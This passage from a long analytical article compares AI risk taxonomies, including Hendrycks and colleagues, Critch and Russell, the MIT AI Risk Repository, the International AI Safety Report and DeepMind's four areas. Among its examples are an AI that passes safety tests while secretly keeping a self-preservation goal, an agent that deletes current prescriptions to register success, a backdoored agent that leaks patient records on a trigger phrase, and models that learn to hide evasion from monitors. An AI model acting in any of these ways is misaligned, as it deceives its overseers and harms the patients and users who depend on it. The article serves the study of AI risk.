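Classifying the blackout requires different evidence under each scheme. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, an investigator would want to know whether the company would have been more careful without a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss two products under competition even though the harm was accidental: the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision, and the Boeing 737 Max, whose two crashes killed 346 people. A rushed release therefore probably belongs under the AI race, but an investigator who noticed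 only that the company had skipped its tests could reasonably choose organizational risks.

The company's knowledge affects the result in Critch and Russell's tree, but competition does not. If an engineer had emailed the directors to warn of a substantial risk, the blackout could move from "worse than expected" to "wilful indifference". The second label is sometimes too harsh, because it would cover both a company that ignored every warning and one that foresaw a substantial risk, worked for years to reduce it and still had an accident. Executives who signed the statement on extinction have acknowledged a substantial risk from AI in general, so a strict reader might never class an accident at their companies as "worse than expected".

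The two schemes differ most over how to classify an AI that seeks power. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a system to pass a large set of safety tests. The system learns to pass them but keeps a goal of preserving itself. It behaves well until so many people depend on it that switching it off would be extremely disruptive, then begins to pursue goals its makers would not have approved. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the system as a rogue AI regardless of what the company knew.

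In Critch and Russell's tree, the AI's own aims don't affect how a catastrophe is classified, because all five questions concern people. The same system would be classed as worse than expected if the company trusted its tests, and as wilful indifference if the company saw warning signs and went ahead. If the system was a research prototype that escaped from a laboratory, it would be classed as bigger than expected. If it grew out of software from many companies, it would fall under diffuse responsibility, and if someone built it as a weapon, the category would depend on whether the builder was a criminal or a state. Critch and Russell do discuss deception and self-preservation by a single AI, but as ways a well-meant product can turn out worse than expected.

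Their approach suits a court or regulator, which must hold a person or company responsible because it can't fine software. It is less useful to an engineer trying to prevent the next such case, because systems with the same technical fault could be spread across all six types. The label "rogue AI" groups most of those systems together, but it doesn't show whether the company was deceived or reckless.

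Even Hendrycks and colleagues split them across categories. They put ChaosGPT under malicious use. Someone built this AI agent on GPT-4 in 2023 and instructed it to "destroy humanity", but it only collected information about nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. Their AI race category includes systems that become selfish through market selection.

The schemes agree more closely on the automated economy. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story much like Critch and Russell's "The Production Web", in which companies automate to keep up with their rivals until people can no longer look after themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues place their story under the AI race, while Critch and Russell place theirs under diffusion of responsibility. In both stories people lose control gradually, and no single company could have prevented this by behaving better.

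### Criticisms and later versions

Critics have objected to classifications of this kind in general more than to either scheme in particular. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, discusses both and finds the choice and grouping of risks in such overviews "fairly subjective". Chin's alternative is to describe each risk by seven properties:

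- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI causes it by succeeding at something or by failing
- whether it comes from people, from AI or from both
- whether one AI system is involved or several
- whether the cause leads to the harm directly or through feedback and chain reactions
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether it is a first effect or a consequence of an earlier one

This kind of description could record that the blackout was unintentional, came from a failure and spread through a chain reaction, without requiring a choice between race and accident. It is still partly subjective. Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mostly on those directly involved. This is hard to reconcile with an attack that causes a pandemic, because most victims would have had no part in it. Chin also chose the six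 risks from those that other writers commonly discuss.

In an appendix to their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues answer some objections, including that focusing on catastrophes could distract from the harm AI already does. They reply that society can work on both, as medical researchers study many diseases at once, and that present problems such as mass surveillance could grow into catastrophes. The comparison with medicine shows that both kinds of work are possible, but not that both would get enough money and attention.

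Another objection is that an AI would need a drive for power to be a serious danger. They answer that people can misuse an AI without such a drive, and that competition may lead people to hand power to AIs voluntarily. If so, a list of catastrophic risks limited to rogue AIs would be incomplete.

Hendrycks kept the four categories in a later textbook but adjusted the definition of rogue AIs. The 2023 paper described them in terms of the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans". The AI Safety Book's *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* refers instead to systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks", which can include systems that aren't superintelligent.

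Critch made larger changes in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which deals only with omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman note that the 2023 taxonomy did not explicitly consider omnicide. Their new tree first separates unintentional from intentional omnicide, then divides intentional omnicide by whether the intent to kill belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. An AI can therefore be the responsible party, which was impossible in the earlier tree.

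The new category is narrower than Hendrycks and colleagues' rogue AIs because it requires an intent to kill. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, robots come to dominate the economy and politics, and solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable. Most people starve, although nobody set out to kill them. A power-seeking AI that caused a famine as a side effect of its plans would presumably also fall under unintentional omnicide rather than the new category.

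Some scenarios fit several categories, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each scenario to the first category on their list that applies. If a government used AI weapons to start a war and the weapons later attacked everyone, the case would count as killing by a state, because states come before AI systems on the list. An intent to kill some people is enough to make a catastrophe intentional, as in the law of murder, so a war between drone fleets that escalated out of control would qualify even if nobody wanted humanity to die.

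Critch and Tsimerman call their five categories exhaustive, but only for events in which people are killed. They leave out a future in which humanity disappears because too few children are born, and they apologise in case the omission is a mistake.

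## Combining 74 classifications in the MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024, dozens of schemes like these existed, and anyone who wanted an overview of AI risks had to read them one at a time. A team led by Peter Slattery at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to combine them. Its AI Risk Repository is a free online database that lists the risks named in published classifications and sorts them all using the same two taxonomies.

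The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository appeared in August 2024, with about 770 entries from 43 documents. The repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) lists three rounds of additions since then. Slattery and colleagues report 1,725 entries from 74 documents in their March 2026 journal article. Some of their most detailed tables exist only for the 2025 version, which had 1,612 entries from 65 documents.

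### Finding the documents

In April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for English-language documents that combined a term for AI, a term such as "risk" or "harm", and a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy". They also followed references and citations and asked experts what was missing. This produced 17,288 records.

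Two reviewers sorted the records with ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. They planned to stop when they met four conditions. These included seeing 50 irrelevant records in a row and finding four important papers they already knew, among them DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy and Critch and Russell's decision tree. A software fault kept one of the four papers far down the queue, so the reviewers switched to a different model, which found it within two records. They screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread. The stopping rules are designed to find 95% of the relevant documents, so the search may have missed a few.

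The team assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from experts. The team later added 31 of the 122 documents that experts and users of the website had recommended. In total, 40 of the 74 documents came from recommendations. The team applied the same criteria to all of them, but a scheme unknown to these experts and users has had little chance of being included since 2024.

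To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and apply it across industries and places. This ruled out schemes for a single field, such as medicine, and papers about a single kind of risk. The collection nevertheless includes *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 paper by Hammond and colleagues that deals only with risks from AI systems that interact with each other.

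### Copying out the risks

Five members of the team then copied each document's categories and subcategories into a spreadsheet, with page numbers. They kept the original wording to avoid adding their own interpretation. Users of the database can therefore trace any entry to its source and compare how different writers describe the same danger.

This approach also means that many risks appear in the database more than once. It includes all three of DeepMind's lists, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so the leaking of private data appears at least three times. A broad category such as "privacy risks" and a subcategory such as "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" count as two entries. The total of 1,725 is therefore a count of headings, although Slattery and colleagues refer at one point to "1,725 distinct risks".

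### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Researchers choose the published scheme that best suits their purpose and try to place every item in it. They group the leftover items by theme, then add, split or rename categories to fit them. They repeat these steps until every relevant item has a place.

Starting from an existing scheme is faster than building categories from nothing, but it influences the result. Existing categories tend to survive, and new ones get added around them. A team that started from Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of catastrophe might have produced a different list from the same 1,725 entries.

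The team needed two starting schemes because lists sorted by cause can't be fitted into lists sorted by harm, or vice versa. For example, the place of "leaking private data" in Critch and Russell's tree depends on what the system's creators expected. The team therefore built a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy, and coded each entry in both wherever its description allowed.

### Yampolskiy's grid and the causal taxonomy

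The causal taxonomy began as a grid from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 paper *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*. The grid classifies AI systems by when they become dangerous and what causes it, giving eight "pathways" labelled A to H.

| Timing | External cause: on purpose | External cause: by mistake | External cause: environment | Internal cause: independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
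| Before deployment | A | C | E | G |
| After deployment | B | D | F | H |

Pathway A covers building an AI system to be dangerous. Pathway B includes using a finished language model to write fake news for political gain. Pathways C and D cover accidents, and E and F cover outside factors that nobody controls. In G and H, the danger comes from the system itself, for example because it keeps improving its own abilities.

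The team chose this grid because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and often cited. To make it usable for coding, they split "cause" into whether the danger came from inside or outside the system and whether anyone intended it. They also added values for "both" and "unclear". These changes increased the number of possible combinations from eight to 80.

Three members of the team tried out this version and ran into problems. "Cause" was too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause, so they replaced it with "actor". They had used "environment" only when a risk had no actor, so it did not belong among the kinds of intent. "Unclear" was easy to confuse with "unintentional". In the next round, they cut each question to three possible answers. Finally, four experts and potential users reviewed the scheme. One objected to "actor" because some AI systems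 are tools, and a tool is not an actor, just as a gun used to kill someone is not. The team changed the word to "entity".

The finished causal taxonomy has 27 combinations:

| Property | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | AI | Other: interaction, ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional: an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Unintentional: an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Other: not clearly specified |
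| Timing | Before deployment | After deployment | Other: both or unspecified |

In the team's first version, a danger that an AI system developed independently counted as unintentional. Under the final definition of intent, a system can cause harm intentionally if the harm is an expected result of pursuing its goal. The causal taxonomy can therefore distinguish a system that intentionally harms its makers from one that fails by accident, which Critch and Russell's tree can't do. In the 2025 tables, 49% of the entries about AI systems with goals of their own are coded "AI" and "intentional".

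The timing question works less well for current products. Companies now release models, then monitor, retrain and release them again. If an update makes a chatbot less accurate, the fault arises after the first release but before the new version's release. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the division into two stages simplifies this cycle.

### From six areas to seven domains

For the domain taxonomy, the team started with the six areas in DeepMind's 2022 paper. One member coded 100 entries and found that many did not fit. The most common of these were about unsafe or unreliable AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and companies or governments that compete too hard or regulate too little. DeepMind's researchers were sorting the harms of language models, so they had little reason to include a category for competition between companies or governments.

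The same person coded another 100 entries against a revised list, and the team reworded categories that applied only to generated text. After the remaining 577 entries from the first version of the database were coded, the team split one subdomain in two, separating AI systems that pursue their own goals from those with dangerous abilities, which brought the total to 23. The team added a 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks, in a later version.

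| Domain | Subdomains | Main additions to DeepMind's areas |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | Decisions by AI systems as well as generated text |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring sensitive information; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | Attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | A separate entry for the loss of shared facts |
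| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Weapons and mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | Handing important decisions to AI |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | Competition and governance failure |
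| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | The whole domain |

Other researchers have since used the 24 subdomains to label incidents, sort governance documents and collect experts' rankings of the risks. The numbering differs between versions, so it helps to check the version before citing a subdomain by number. In the journal article, 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 covers fraud. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, reverses these two numbers.

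The additions made the list broader but less consistent. The domain taxonomy is supposed to sort risks by their effects, yet "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are causes, and "dangerous capabilities" is a hazard. An AI system's ability to design a virus, for example, counts as a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt. The case belongs under "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" if terrorists use the system to make the virus, and under "AI pursuing its own goals" if the system makes it in pursuit of its own aims. The three subdomains therefore cover one ability and two ways it could lead to the same deaths. Slattery and colleagues concede that the database does not distinguish between a risk that leads to harm, such as a poorly trained model, and the harm itself.

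### Which causes the documents describe

In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues attribute the risk to AI in 42% of the coded entries and to humans in 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. The split by timing is much less even, with 62% of entries placed after deployment and 13% before.

The most common of the 27 combinations is deliberate harm by a person using a released system, at 18% of entries. Unintentional harm by a released system is second, at 14%. These roughly match the everyday ideas of misuse and malfunction, but together they account for only about a third of the entries. Much of the rest has at least one "other" code, often because the writer did not say who was responsible or whether the harm was intentional.

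The shares of risks attributed to AI and to humans have moved closer together as the collection has grown. When MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, announced the first version, AI accounted for 51% of the risks and humans for 34%. In less than two years, that gap shrank from 17 percentage points to four. It shrank because the team added documents that describe more of the risks as human actions, not because AI systems became less dangerous.

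The small share for risks before deployment could mean that writers neglect the dangers of developing AI, such as a model that causes harm while its makers are still testing it, or that fewer things go wrong at that stage. Slattery and colleagues raise the first possibility but say the right balance depends on evidence about how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not collect.

### How much each document covers

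In the 2025 version, the median document mentioned eight of the domain taxonomy's 24 subdomains, and none mentioned all of them. Documents can also have little in common with each other, as those behind the earlier schemes show.

| Document | Subdomains (2025) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | 4 | Cyberattacks and weapons; competitive dynamics; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness |
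| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | 6 | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; concentration of power; competitive dynamics; governance failure; AI pursuing its own goals |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | 13 | All of discrimination and toxicity; all of malicious actors and misuse; privacy; false information; overreliance; concentration of power; inequality; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm |

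The only subdomain on all three lists is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Together the three documents cover 17 subdomains, but none of them covers attacks on AI systems, which 37% of the documents in the repository mention, or lack of transparency, which 33% mention.

A 2024 catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues covers the most subdomains, with a total of 19 in the 2025 table. The journal version gives the maximum as 20. The difference probably comes from the subdomain for multi-agent risks, which the 2025 table marks for the catalogue but seems to leave out of the totals, since Hammond and colleagues' paper on multi-agent risks has a total of zero.

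Covering more subdomains does not necessarily make a scheme better, because the count partly measures how finely a document divides its subject. Each entry gets only one subdomain, so a document with few categories can't cover many. Critch and Russell's tree is exhaustive by design, but if each of its six types gets a single code, it can cover at most six of the 24 subdomains. A long list of narrow risks can cover many more, even if it leaves out something important.

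### The rarest topics

The two rarest subdomains in the 2026 version are AI welfare, which 3% of documents mention, and multi-agent risks, which 7% mention. AI welfare concerns whether AI systems could have experiences and suffer mistreatment. In the 2025 tables, the next rarest were pollution of the information ecosystem (16%), unequal performance across groups (17%) and competitive dynamics (21%), while 63% of documents mentioned unfair discrimination and 59% mentioned privacy.

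Slattery and colleagues conclude that future taxonomies may need to pay more attention to the rare topics. They may be right, but two features of their method make these topics look rarer than they are. One is that the collection excludes papers on a single kind of risk. This rules out specialist papers on AI welfare, such as *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which the team cites. The 3% figure reflects how rarely general lists of AI risks include AI welfare, not how much research exists on it.

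The other is the age of the category. In the 2025 tables, only three documents are marked for multi-agent risks, and all three were added in the April 2025 update. None of the 56 older documents is marked, including Critch and Russell's paper, although "The Production Web" and the flash crash are both about interacting systems. The most likely explanation is that the team created the subdomain for the new documents and did not go back through the old ones.

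### One coder and one category

The team could code 86% of the entries with the causal taxonomy and 87% with the domain taxonomy. Most of the others gave too little detail or did not describe a risk. One was just the heading "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of what could go wrong.

These percentages are weak evidence that the categories are good, because the team revised the categories until the entries fitted. Documents added later are a better test. The first 43 documents led to 23 subdomains, and the next 31 required only one more. This suggests the list is close to complete for the kind of document the team collects. However, some subdomains are so broad that almost anything could fit in them. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers any system that fails to do its job, from one that misreads a road sign to a medical program that can't weigh one patient's needs against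 another's.

Only one person coded each entry, and a second person might have chosen a different subdomain. For example, the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose of fever syrup fits three subdomains, each in a different domain. It fits "false or misleading information", whose definition includes physical harm from believing something false. It also fits "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes relying on AI in a medical emergency, and "lack of capability or robustness", which includes failures in critical applications. A careful coder could have good reasons to pick any of the three as the most relevant.

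Allowing only one code per entry also makes each document seem to cover less than it does. If a document's only entry on false claims is about AI-generated propaganda, the document may get a mark for disinformation but not for misinformation.

### How wording decides the cause

The causal codes depend heavily on wording, because the coders recorded who or what each writer presented as the cause and didn't try to infer what the writer meant. Two descriptions of the same harm from the same model can therefore get different codes. The entity is AI if an entry reads "the model produces stereotypes" and human if it reads "developers choose biased training data".

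The 2025 tables list AI as the cause in 70% of entries on unfair discrimination, and humans in 15%. Slattery and colleagues warn that many of the writers probably meant to hold developers responsible but used phrases like "the model generates...". The 70% may therefore reflect the wording common in technical writing more than whom the writers blame.

The 2025 tables list AI as the cause in 48% of entries on environmental harm and people as the cause in 31%, even though people decide whether to build data centres and which power suppliers to use. AI is also listed as the cause in 90% of entries on false information, but a company decides whether a model is accurate enough to release.

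Because the coders followed the writers' words, readers can check the codes against the text. If the coders had tried to identify who or what was really responsible for each risk, the results would have depended on their own views about responsibility. The causal codes are a reasonable record of how people write about AI risks, but a much less reliable guide to what causes the harm.

In the same article, Slattery and colleagues nevertheless recommend the codes as a guide for regulators, who could address risks attributed to humans with training requirements and those attributed to AI with technical standards. For discrimination, this would put most of the effort into testing the model's output. A rule about how companies collect training data might do more, but a regulator who followed the codes would associate it with the 15% of entries that attribute the risk to humans.

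### Counting mentions

The repository's percentages show only how often a topic appears in published lists. Slattery and colleagues note that the database does not estimate the likelihood or severity of risks or record how they affect one another. They also say that including a risk does not mean they endorse it.

How much attention a risk appears to receive depends on whether one counts entries or documents. In the 2025 tables, toxic content accounts for more entries than unfair discrimination (8% versus 6%), but fewer documents mention it (33% versus 63%). Documents that cover toxic content tend to split it into more headings. For example, a safety test that lists hate speech, pornography, violence and profanity separately adds four entries, while a report with one long chapter on discrimination adds one.

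Repetition affects both measures. Researchers often borrow from earlier taxonomies, as DeepMind's did in 2023. If ten documents copy a risk from the same paper, the repository records ten mentions, although only one group of researchers may have judged the risk important. The three DeepMind lists alone supply three documents for each of the 13 subdomains the 2022 paper covers.

The collection's age also matters when interpreting its counts. Of the 74 documents, 27 do not define the kind of AI they discuss, and 13 deal with large language models, the largest named group. Slattery and colleagues point out that few deal with AI agents. By late 2026, agents were in everyday use, and companies had reported agents working around restrictions or weakening safety monitoring. A risk from agents could have a low count because most of the writers had not yet seen an agent.

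## Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report uses only three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Governments asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and makes no policy recommendations.

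The misuse and malfunction categories follow an old distinction between intentional and accidental harm, and the systemic risk category arose from criticism of that distinction.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system goes wrong. Earlier steps may matter more. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. If they are right, railways contributed to a catastrophe even though nobody misused them and they worked as intended.

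Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a "structural perspective" with two questions. One is how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, a country with nuclear weapons deters attack because it can strike back. If AI helped its rivals find its hidden submarines and missiles, the country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems, but AI would have made it more likely.

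The other question is how existing pressures affect the way people build and use AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash a simple accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had disabled it. They feared that braking too often would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

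Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. The Uber crash fits this description only if one looks beyond the single event, because one engineer could have prevented the crash by leaving the brake on. The same pressures would still have applied to the next decision and to other companies. More engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted regulation and legal liability to change the incentives. Countries have no common regulator, so for them Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to agreements such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

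They meant the structural perspective to complement the other two, so the Uber crash could be an accident with structural causes. Later writers often made it a third category, which forces a choice between categories for each risk. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes "would have vague boundaries", and adds that structural risks can overlap with misuse and accidents.

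### Thirteen headings become eight

The table compares the risks in the January 2025 edition with those in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February.

| Category | 2025 heading | 2026 heading |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
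| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias | None |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI R&D divide | None |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | None |
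| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | None |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | None |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | None |
| Systemic risks | None | Risks to human autonomy |

The 2026 edition dropped six of the 2025 edition's headings and added one. It kept all four headings under malicious use but only one of six under systemic risks. No risk moved from one category to another, although the discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download, moved from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management. Going by the tables of contents, systemic risks took up about 39 of the 87 pages on the three categories in 2025, and 12 of 51 in 2026. Malicious use had 26 pages in both editions, so its share of the pages rose from 30% to about half.

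Between the two editions, Bengio's team published a shorter update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025). It covered advances in AI capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems, but did not repeat the full survey of the three categories.

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, for two reasons. Policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is most limited, because they may have to act before the evidence is clear. Other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, can also assess AI's wider effects. The distinction between frontier risks and wider effects follows the declaration governments made at Bletchley Park, which linked misuse, control and cybersecurity to the frontier and listed fairness, privacy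 and human rights among AI's broader impacts.

A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics in the 2025 edition that fall outside the new focus. It does not mention market concentration or the research divide between countries. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister includes "concentration of power" among the challenges the report reviews, but none of the risk headings covers it.

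The stated reasons explain only some of these choices. Bengio's 2025 edition lists scams, fake intimate images, unreliable answers, bias and privacy violations together as well-established harms. The 2026 edition still includes the first three, but bias and privacy no longer have their own headings. Fake content is arguably tied to the frontier because better models produce more convincing fakes, but the same argument would favour keeping environmental risks, since training larger models uses more electricity.

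Some of the missing topics come up elsewhere in the 2026 edition, but no longer as risks. The chapter on capabilities mentions electricity use as something that might slow AI progress. It also mentions that models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data. If the pharmacy chatbot made more errors in Javanese than in English, a reader would probably look under bias in the 2025 edition, but would find the problem among the limits of current systems in the 2026 edition.

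The UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, released a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel grouped its findings into seven domains. One includes environmental implications, and another covers human rights, information and democracy. Privacy and bias could fit under human rights, and market concentration under the domain on the economy, but copyright has no obvious place in the list.

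### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a similar division. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can match highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. The paper focuses on harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes.

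| Area | Who intends or knows about the harm? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user, against the developer's wishes | Keep dangerous abilities away from attackers |
| Misalignment | The AI system, against the developer's wishes | Train the system better, and limit the damage it can do if training fails |
| Mistakes | Nobody; the system does not know that its actions will cause harm | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
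| Structural risks | No single person or system is at fault | New norms and institutions |

Shah and colleagues sort risks by intent to group those that call for similar defences. Against misuse, a developer can check who gets access, refuse dangerous requests and protect the model from theft. These measures do little if the system itself is the adversary. For misalignment, they propose better supervision during training, so that the system learns the right goals. As a second line of defence, they propose restricting the system's permissions and monitoring what it does, as one would with an employee who might be disloyal.

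Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be less likely, because a mistaken system doesn't try to get around safeguards and engineers have long experience of preventing errors. They leave out structural risks because each may need its own solution, and a single developer can often do little about them. These are reasons to limit the scope of a technical paper, but they don't show that structural risks are smaller.

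Rohin Shah had distinguished accidents from structural risks in an earlier discussion of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 Max crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the word more broadly, applying it to a crash in which Uber's engineers had knowingly accepted a danger.

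Bengio and colleagues say their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and Shah and colleagues say the same of their four areas. In one example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. This case combines misalignment and misuse, so they would use defences against both.

### A harmless instruction and a secret one

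Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI agent to clear old orders from the pharmacy's computer. The agent also deletes current prescriptions, and several patients go without their medicine. Because nobody meant any harm, the International AI Safety Report would classify this as a malfunction, under reliability challenges.

In DeepMind's scheme, how the deletion is classified depends on what the agent knew. If it confused current prescriptions with old ones, it made a mistake. If it knew they were current and deleted them anyway, because an empty list would count as success, it was misaligned. The pharmacist would see the same missing files either way. Backups would help in both cases, but better information about dates would prevent only the mistake.

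An investigator might try to tell a mistake from misalignment by reading the reasoning the agent wrote while it worked. This reasoning is useful but not fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers penalise models for evading oversight, the models sometimes learn to produce outputs that get past the monitoring. Mistakes and misalignment are therefore hardest to distinguish when a system has learned to hide what it is doing.

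The agent's developer might also have known about the fault and sold the agent anyway. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Critch and Russell's decision tree classifies such behaviour as wilful indifference if the harm is large enough to affect society. The International AI Safety Report has no separate category for it, and would probably still treat the deleted prescriptions as a malfunction.

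Now suppose an engineer at the company that built the agent secretly trains it to send patients' records to a criminal whenever a certain phrase appears in an order. The engineer intends the harm, which points to malicious use. But the pharmacist and the company see a system doing something they never wanted, which looks like a malfunction. The 2026 edition contains a similar overlap. It classifies loss of control as a malfunction, but includes under that heading the possibility that someone could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

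DeepMind's definitions don't settle the case easily either. The pharmacist is innocent, so no user has misused the agent. If the agent knows it is acting against the company's wishes, the case counts as misalignment, even though a human criminal gave it the goal. If the company's managers ordered the secret training, the agent is doing what its developer intended, and the case fits neither misuse nor misalignment as the table defines them. Screening the pharmacy's requests would do little good in any of these versions. The company would need to watch its own staff, and if the managers were responsible, someone outside the company would have to inspect the model.

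The causal taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues handles this case better because it records cause and timing separately. A coder would classify a clear description of the sabotage as human, intentional and before deployment, without needing to know whether the agent had been misused or had malfunctioned.

### What the systemic risks have in common

Bengio's 2025 edition introduces systemic risks partly by what they are not, as risks "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models". Bengio and colleagues define them more directly in 2026, as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. (EU law uses the same term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.)

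Effects on jobs fit the 2026 definition well. One company that replaces its translators with AI has little effect on translators' wages, but thousands of companies doing so could change the whole profession. Market concentration fits too, because a fault in one model can disrupt many hospitals and banks at once only if they all depend on that model.

Several of the other headings fit less well:

- **Copyright:** a dispute can begin when a developer collects training data, before anyone has used the model.
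- **The research divide:** this stems largely from unequal access to the computing power needed to develop AI.
- **Privacy:** the 2025 edition includes both models that leak their training data, which resembles a malfunction, and criminals who use AI to infer people's secrets, which is malicious use.
- **Human autonomy:** someone can become dependent on an AI companion even if few other people use one.

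These risks seem to be grouped together mainly because they fit under neither of the first two headings, or under both. This kind of category has practical advantages, such as letting Bengio's team drop five of the category's six headings and add another without changing the overall scheme. But the label is little help in choosing remedies. Restricting access to dangerous abilities is a plausible response to most malicious use, whereas lost jobs, copyright disputes and water use in data centres share no comparable remedy.

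The report also draws the boundary between malicious use and systemic risk inconsistently. In the 2026 edition, the section on influence and manipulation, which falls under malicious use, covers criminals who trick people into sending money, but also companion apps that make users dependent without anyone intending it. Dependence on AI companions appears again under human autonomy, which is classed as a systemic risk, so the same harm is in two categories.

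The systemic category leaves out much of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add. Its headings mostly concern their first question, how AI affects society. No risk heading covers their second, which was about the pressures that lead people to build unsafe AI. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used a separate term, "cross-cutting risk factor", for a condition that contributes to several risks, and commercial pressure would fit that description. The 2026 edition instead discusses pressure to put speed before safety among the difficulties of risk management. Its chapter on risks covers how a car like Uber's might fail, but has no heading for why Uber's engineers had switched off the brake.

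The gradual loss of human control is also hard to find in the report. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they have little influence left. Their section on loss of control covers only the active kind, and the 2026 edition discusses the passive kind only in part, under risks to human autonomy. Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web", in which automated companies slowly escape human direction, is closer to the passive kind.

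## Risk categories in law in the European Union and California

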